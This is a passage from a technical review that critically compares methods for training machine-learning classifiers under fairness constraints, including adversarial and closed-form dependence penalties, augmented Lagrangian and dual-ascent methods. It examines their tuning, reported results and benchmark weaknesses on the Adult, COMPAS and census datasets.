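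Tuning may explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues used the same predictor architecture and training schedule for every method and searched over penalty weights for each. They tried ten weights between 0.5 and 3.5 for the adversary, 15 between 0.1 and 1,000 for HSIC, and 15 between 0.000001 and 150 for their own penalty. Equal ranges would not be fair because the penalties have different scales, but the adversary's weights span only a factor of seven, which is a narrow search. They also list no search over the number of adversary steps or the adversary's learning rate, which determine whether the adversary can adapt as fast as the predictor changes.

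Their own penalty is less robust than the table suggests. In a separate test on the same data, they varied the bandwidth of its kernel. A bandwidth of 10 gave an accuracy of 85.5% and an independence gap of 20.3 points, larger than with no penalty. They say in one place that they used this bandwidth in the main experiments, and in another that they set the bandwidth by a rule based on the data. For a bandwidth of 1, one table gives an accuracy of 84.7% and another gives 24.8%. The lower figure equals the share of people in the data with high incomes, so that model probably predicted a high income for nearly everyone.

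The results for the direct penalties also show that a developer who wants equal opportunity can worsen it by choosing a method for its independence results. The gap penalty almost removed the independence gap but raised the gap in true-positive rates from 8.4 to 20.2 points. HSIC had nearly the same effect.

Direct penalties also have no stable ranking. On Adult, the gap penalty left a smaller independence gap than HSIC, but on COMPAS, with race as the attribute, HSIC reduced the gap from 17.2 points under ordinary training to 2.2, while the gap penalty reduced it to 8.7. Liu and colleagues also divided Adult into four groups by sex and race and gave each of four direct penalties a weight of 0.5. With every penalty, the highest and lowest selection rates still differed by 24 to 27 points. They don't report this difference for ordinary training, so it is impossible to tell how much the penalties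 reduced it.

Both papers report the same number of people and the same number of processed features for each dataset they share, which suggests that Liu and colleagues reused the benchmark's data preparation. The two papers' agreement about adversarial instability is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

### Neural adversaries against closed-form ones

If an adversary is necessary, the convergence theory supports using one that the program can solve exactly or whose objective is concave. Lowy and colleagues provided earlier experimental support for this in 2022 with ERMI, which uses a matrix adversary. They tested it on the Adult dataset with batches of 1 to 64 people, on a neural classifier of toxic comments, and on the Communities and Crime dataset with up to 18 sensitive attributes. They reported that their own method had the best trade-off in every setting and that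 its advantage was largest with small batches or many attributes.

The small-batch result is more convincing than the result for 18 attributes, because the method's unbiased gradients explain it. Eighteen yes/no attributes define 262,144 possible groups, but the dataset describes only about 2,000 communities, so more than 99% of the groups are empty. A small measured violation therefore does not show how the model would treat those groups. The competing methods also used different dependence measures, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of the adversary's form.

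Giuliani and Lombardi came closer to isolating the effect of the estimator. They estimated maximal correlation with a pair of neural networks, with polynomials of degree 5, and with a faster polynomial variant that transforms only one variable at a time. They used the same Lagrangian method, tolerance, and kind of predictor for all three, with five-fold cross-validation. The sensitive attributes were continuous. Each cell in the last three columns gives the model's score on held-out data, then the held-out dependence. The score is $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) for the first two datasets and AUROC for Adult.

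| Data and sensitive attribute | Tolerance | Score, no constraint | Pair of networks | Full polynomial | Fast polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 US census, income | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.19; 0.35 | 0.20; 0.36 | 0.22; 0.36 |
| Communities, share of white residents | 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.28; 0.46 | 0.27; 0.37 | 0.27; 0.36 |
| Adult, age | 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.88; 0.20 | 0.88; 0.19 | 0.87; 0.20 |

Predictive performance hardly depended on the estimator. On the census data, for instance, the scores were 0.19 ± 0.04 for the networks and 0.20 ± 0.02 for the full polynomial. Giuliani and Lombardi say that the networks often did slightly worse, and suggest that the networks overestimate the dependence, but the differences are too small to support this.

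The loss in predictive performance from the constraint depended far more on the data. On the census data, where the task was to predict child poverty with income as the sensitive attribute, the constraint removed more than two thirds of the model's explanatory power. Income is so closely tied to child poverty that a model can hardly predict one without revealing the other. On Adult, limiting the dependence on age to 0.2 lowered AUROC by about three points.

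Models trained with each of the three estimators met the tolerance on held-out census data, and met it or came within rounding of it on Adult. All three missed it on Communities, the smallest dataset. The model trained with the networks missed it by the most, but the comparison is not quite fair, since Giuliani and Lombardi scored each model with the estimator that had trained it. A dependence of 0.46 estimated by the networks and 0.37 estimated by the polynomials could describe equally dependent models. Scoring every model with all three estimators, or with a fresh adversary, would have shown whether they were equally dependent.

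The clearest difference was in running time. The pair of networks added 54 to 58 seconds to unconstrained training on every dataset, even with the warm start described earlier. The full polynomial added 33 to 42 seconds, and the fast variant added 6 or 7. So for a continuous attribute, the closed-form estimators gave similar predictive performance while adding between a ninth and three quarters as much time as the networks.

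Kong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, replace the adversary with a kernel distance that has a closed form. For each person, their method estimates the distribution of the internal representation among people with similar attribute values and measures its distance from the overall distribution. They chose a closed form because an adversary would have to solve a separate maximisation for every person in the data. They report better trade-offs than earlier penalties for continuous attributes, and than variants of adversarial methods such as that of Madras and colleagues.

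That second comparison is a weak test of adversaries because Madras and colleagues designed their method for separate groups. Kong and colleagues describe their objective as a Lagrangian dual problem, but the user sets its multiplier as a hyperparameter. Their experiments therefore test a fixed penalty weight and provide no evidence on dual ascent.

### Constraints against penalties

Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, compared constrained with penalised training on recent US census data. They had not proposed any of the algorithms they tested. Their first test used data on 17,917 people from Oklahoma. The task was to predict whether a person's income exceeded $50,000, and the sensitive attribute was race, coded as white or non-white. They trained a small network ten times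 with each method.

Two of the four constrained methods use Lagrange multipliers: the augmented Lagrangian and a smoothed version with a term that keeps the parameters near a slowly moving reference point. The other two have no multipliers. The switching subgradient method steps down the gradient of the loss when the constraint holds and down the gradient of the constraint when it does not. Stochastic Ghost solves a small quadratic problem at each step to find a direction that improves both the loss and the constraint. The penalised baseline adds a term from the Fairret software library that discourages differences in accuracy between groups.

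| Method | Independence score | Separation score | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.098 ± 0.005 | 0.155 ± 0.015 | 0.209 ± 0.019 |
| Fairret penalty | 0.091 ± 0.016 | 0.141 ± 0.028 | 0.211 ± 0.019 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.058 ± 0.012 | 0.114 ± 0.014 | 0.244 ± 0.007 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.083 ± 0.006 | 0.108 ± 0.018 | 0.223 ± 0.013 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.086 ± 0.024 | 0.123 ± 0.059 | 0.239 ± 0.020 |
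| Switching subgradient | 0.103 ± 0.018 | 0.168 ± 0.036 | 0.212 ± 0.020 |

These are test results, and lower is better in every column. The smoothed augmented Lagrangian reduced the independence score by 15% and the separation score by 30%, and raised the error rate by 1.4 percentage points. Both reductions are large compared with the variation between runs, but the rise in error is only about twice its standard error. An error rate measured on a test set of 1,792 people also has a standard error of about one percentage point.

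The scores are hard to interpret. According to the printed formula, each is an average distance from the mean rate, which for two groups is half the gap. The plain model's independence gap would then be 0.196, nearly twice the 0.101 difference between the groups' base rates. That is possible, but the scores may instead be the gaps themselves. The methods rank in the same order either way.

More seriously, none of the methods constrained independence or separation. Kliachkin and colleagues limited the difference between the groups' average prediction losses to 0.005, because the loss, unlike a selection rate, is continuous. Equal losses do not imply either criterion. The perfect classifier in the running example has zero loss in both groups but an independence gap of 0.2.

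The switching subgradient method violated the loss constraint less than any other method, by an average of 0.003 on the validation data, compared with 0.007 for the smoothed augmented Lagrangian. Yet its average independence and separation scores were slightly worse than those of plain training. The modest improvements in the table are therefore side effects of constraining the loss, and give little evidence of what the same algorithms could do with a constraint on selection rates.

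The penalised baseline also differed from the constrained methods in what it targeted, since it penalised differences in accuracy while they limited differences in loss. Kliachkin and colleagues chose its penalty weight mainly by how well the resulting model met the loss constraint. They used a weight of 3, which gave a validation loss of 0.539, while a weight of 1 gave 0.406 and a somewhat larger violation. A developer with different priorities would have chosen another weight and reported different results for the baseline.

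Their second test is much better matched. It used data from Virginia, with marital status as a sensitive attribute with five values, and applied the penalty and the constraint to the same quantity, the distance of each group's loss from the average of the groups' losses. The limit was 0.05. While tuning, Kliachkin and colleagues gave every setting five runs of 60 seconds and recorded results on validation data:

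| Method and setting | Loss | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight 0 | 0.432 | 0.075 |
| Penalty weight 0.3 | 0.475 | 0.030 |
| Penalty weight 0.4 | 0.512 | 0.001 |
| Penalty weight 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.000 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian, four pairs of learning rates | 0.530 to 0.542 | 0.000 |
| Switching subgradient, chosen setting | 0.519 | 0.001 |

With a weight of 0.4, the penalty had a lower loss than the augmented Lagrangian and a negligible violation, although Kliachkin and colleagues call the final performance of the methods comparable. The augmented Lagrangian's advantage was that it worked with all four pairs of learning rates, whereas the penalty clearly violated the limit at a weight of 0.3 and gave up more accuracy than necessary at 0.5. Ramirez and colleagues had found the same pattern in their test with a single constraint on the average prediction.

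Models that met the limit in training did not always meet it on new people. In the final runs, the penalised model satisfied every constraint on the training data but eventually violated the constraint for divorced people on the test data. The loss difference of the constrained models in Oklahoma also drifted towards negative values on test data.

Boero and colleagues used COMPAS to compare two constrained methods, plain dual ascent and the augmented Lagrangian, with the same hyperparameters. They constrained sensitivity to the recorded gender or race, not independence or separation. In the fall from 7.6% to 1.5% reported earlier, the first figure is for the last model from plain dual ascent and the second is for the last model from the augmented Lagrangian. The augmented Lagrangian was also slightly more accurate on held-out data, and plain dual ascent oscillated most on the constraints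 that were hardest to meet.

Another arm of the experiment made each prediction with a model picked at random from those that plain dual ascent had produced during training. Its accuracy and fairness were comparable to those of the last augmented Lagrangian model. Plain dual ascent had therefore found good models on average but did not end on one. The augmented Lagrangian still has an advantage for an organisation that has to deploy a single model. However, the two methods used the same hyperparameters, which may not have suited both equally well. A lower learning rate for the multiplier might have made plain dual ascent more stable.

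### What nobody held fixed

Comparing figures across papers is not a reliable way to fill the gaps between these experiments. Han and colleagues found that five earlier papers had reported accuracies on Adult ranging from about 68% to about 85%, which they attribute to differences in data preparation and splits. The five papers also tested different fairness methods, which would account for some of the range, but a reader cannot separate the two causes. A two-point difference between papers therefore doesn't show that one method is more accurate, since data preparation alone might shift the result by more.

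Adult is also overused. Edwards and Storkey tested on it in 2015, and Lowy, Liu, Han, Giuliani and their colleagues have all done so since. Researchers have spent a decade choosing methods and settings by their results on the same 45,222 people, so some of the reported progress is probably specific to those people. Kliachkin and colleagues reduced this problem by using newer census data, but the task was again to predict incomes above $50,000.

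Most of the favourable results also come from the inventors of the winning method. This is true of ERMI, the polynomial estimators, the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty, the kernel method for continuous attributes and the augmented Lagrangian for COMPAS. Inventors know how to tune their own method and have less reason to tune a rival's carefully. This probably affects adversarial training most, because it has the most settings that can go wrong. The Fair Fairness Benchmark and the Oklahoma and Virginia tests avoid this bias, but the benchmark doesn't include dual ascent, and the Oklahoma and Virginia tests don't include an adversary.

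None of the experiments described here compares a fixed-weight adversarial penalty with dual ascent using the same dependence measure and computing budget. Giuliani and Lombardi had nearly everything needed for this comparison, since they ran a neural adversary inside a Lagrangian method, but they left out a fixed penalty weight because it would have required a separate tuning phase. A fair comparison would count that tuning in the computing budget. If finding a good weight takes seven training runs, dual ascent should also get seven runs to tune its learning rates.

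Such a comparison would also need many more runs than usual. Suppose one method varies between runs as much as the adversary in Liu and colleagues' table, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, and the other varies as little as the gap penalty. An experiment would need about 110 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points between their average gaps at the 5% significance level. If both methods varied as little as the gap penalty, about four runs of each would be enough.
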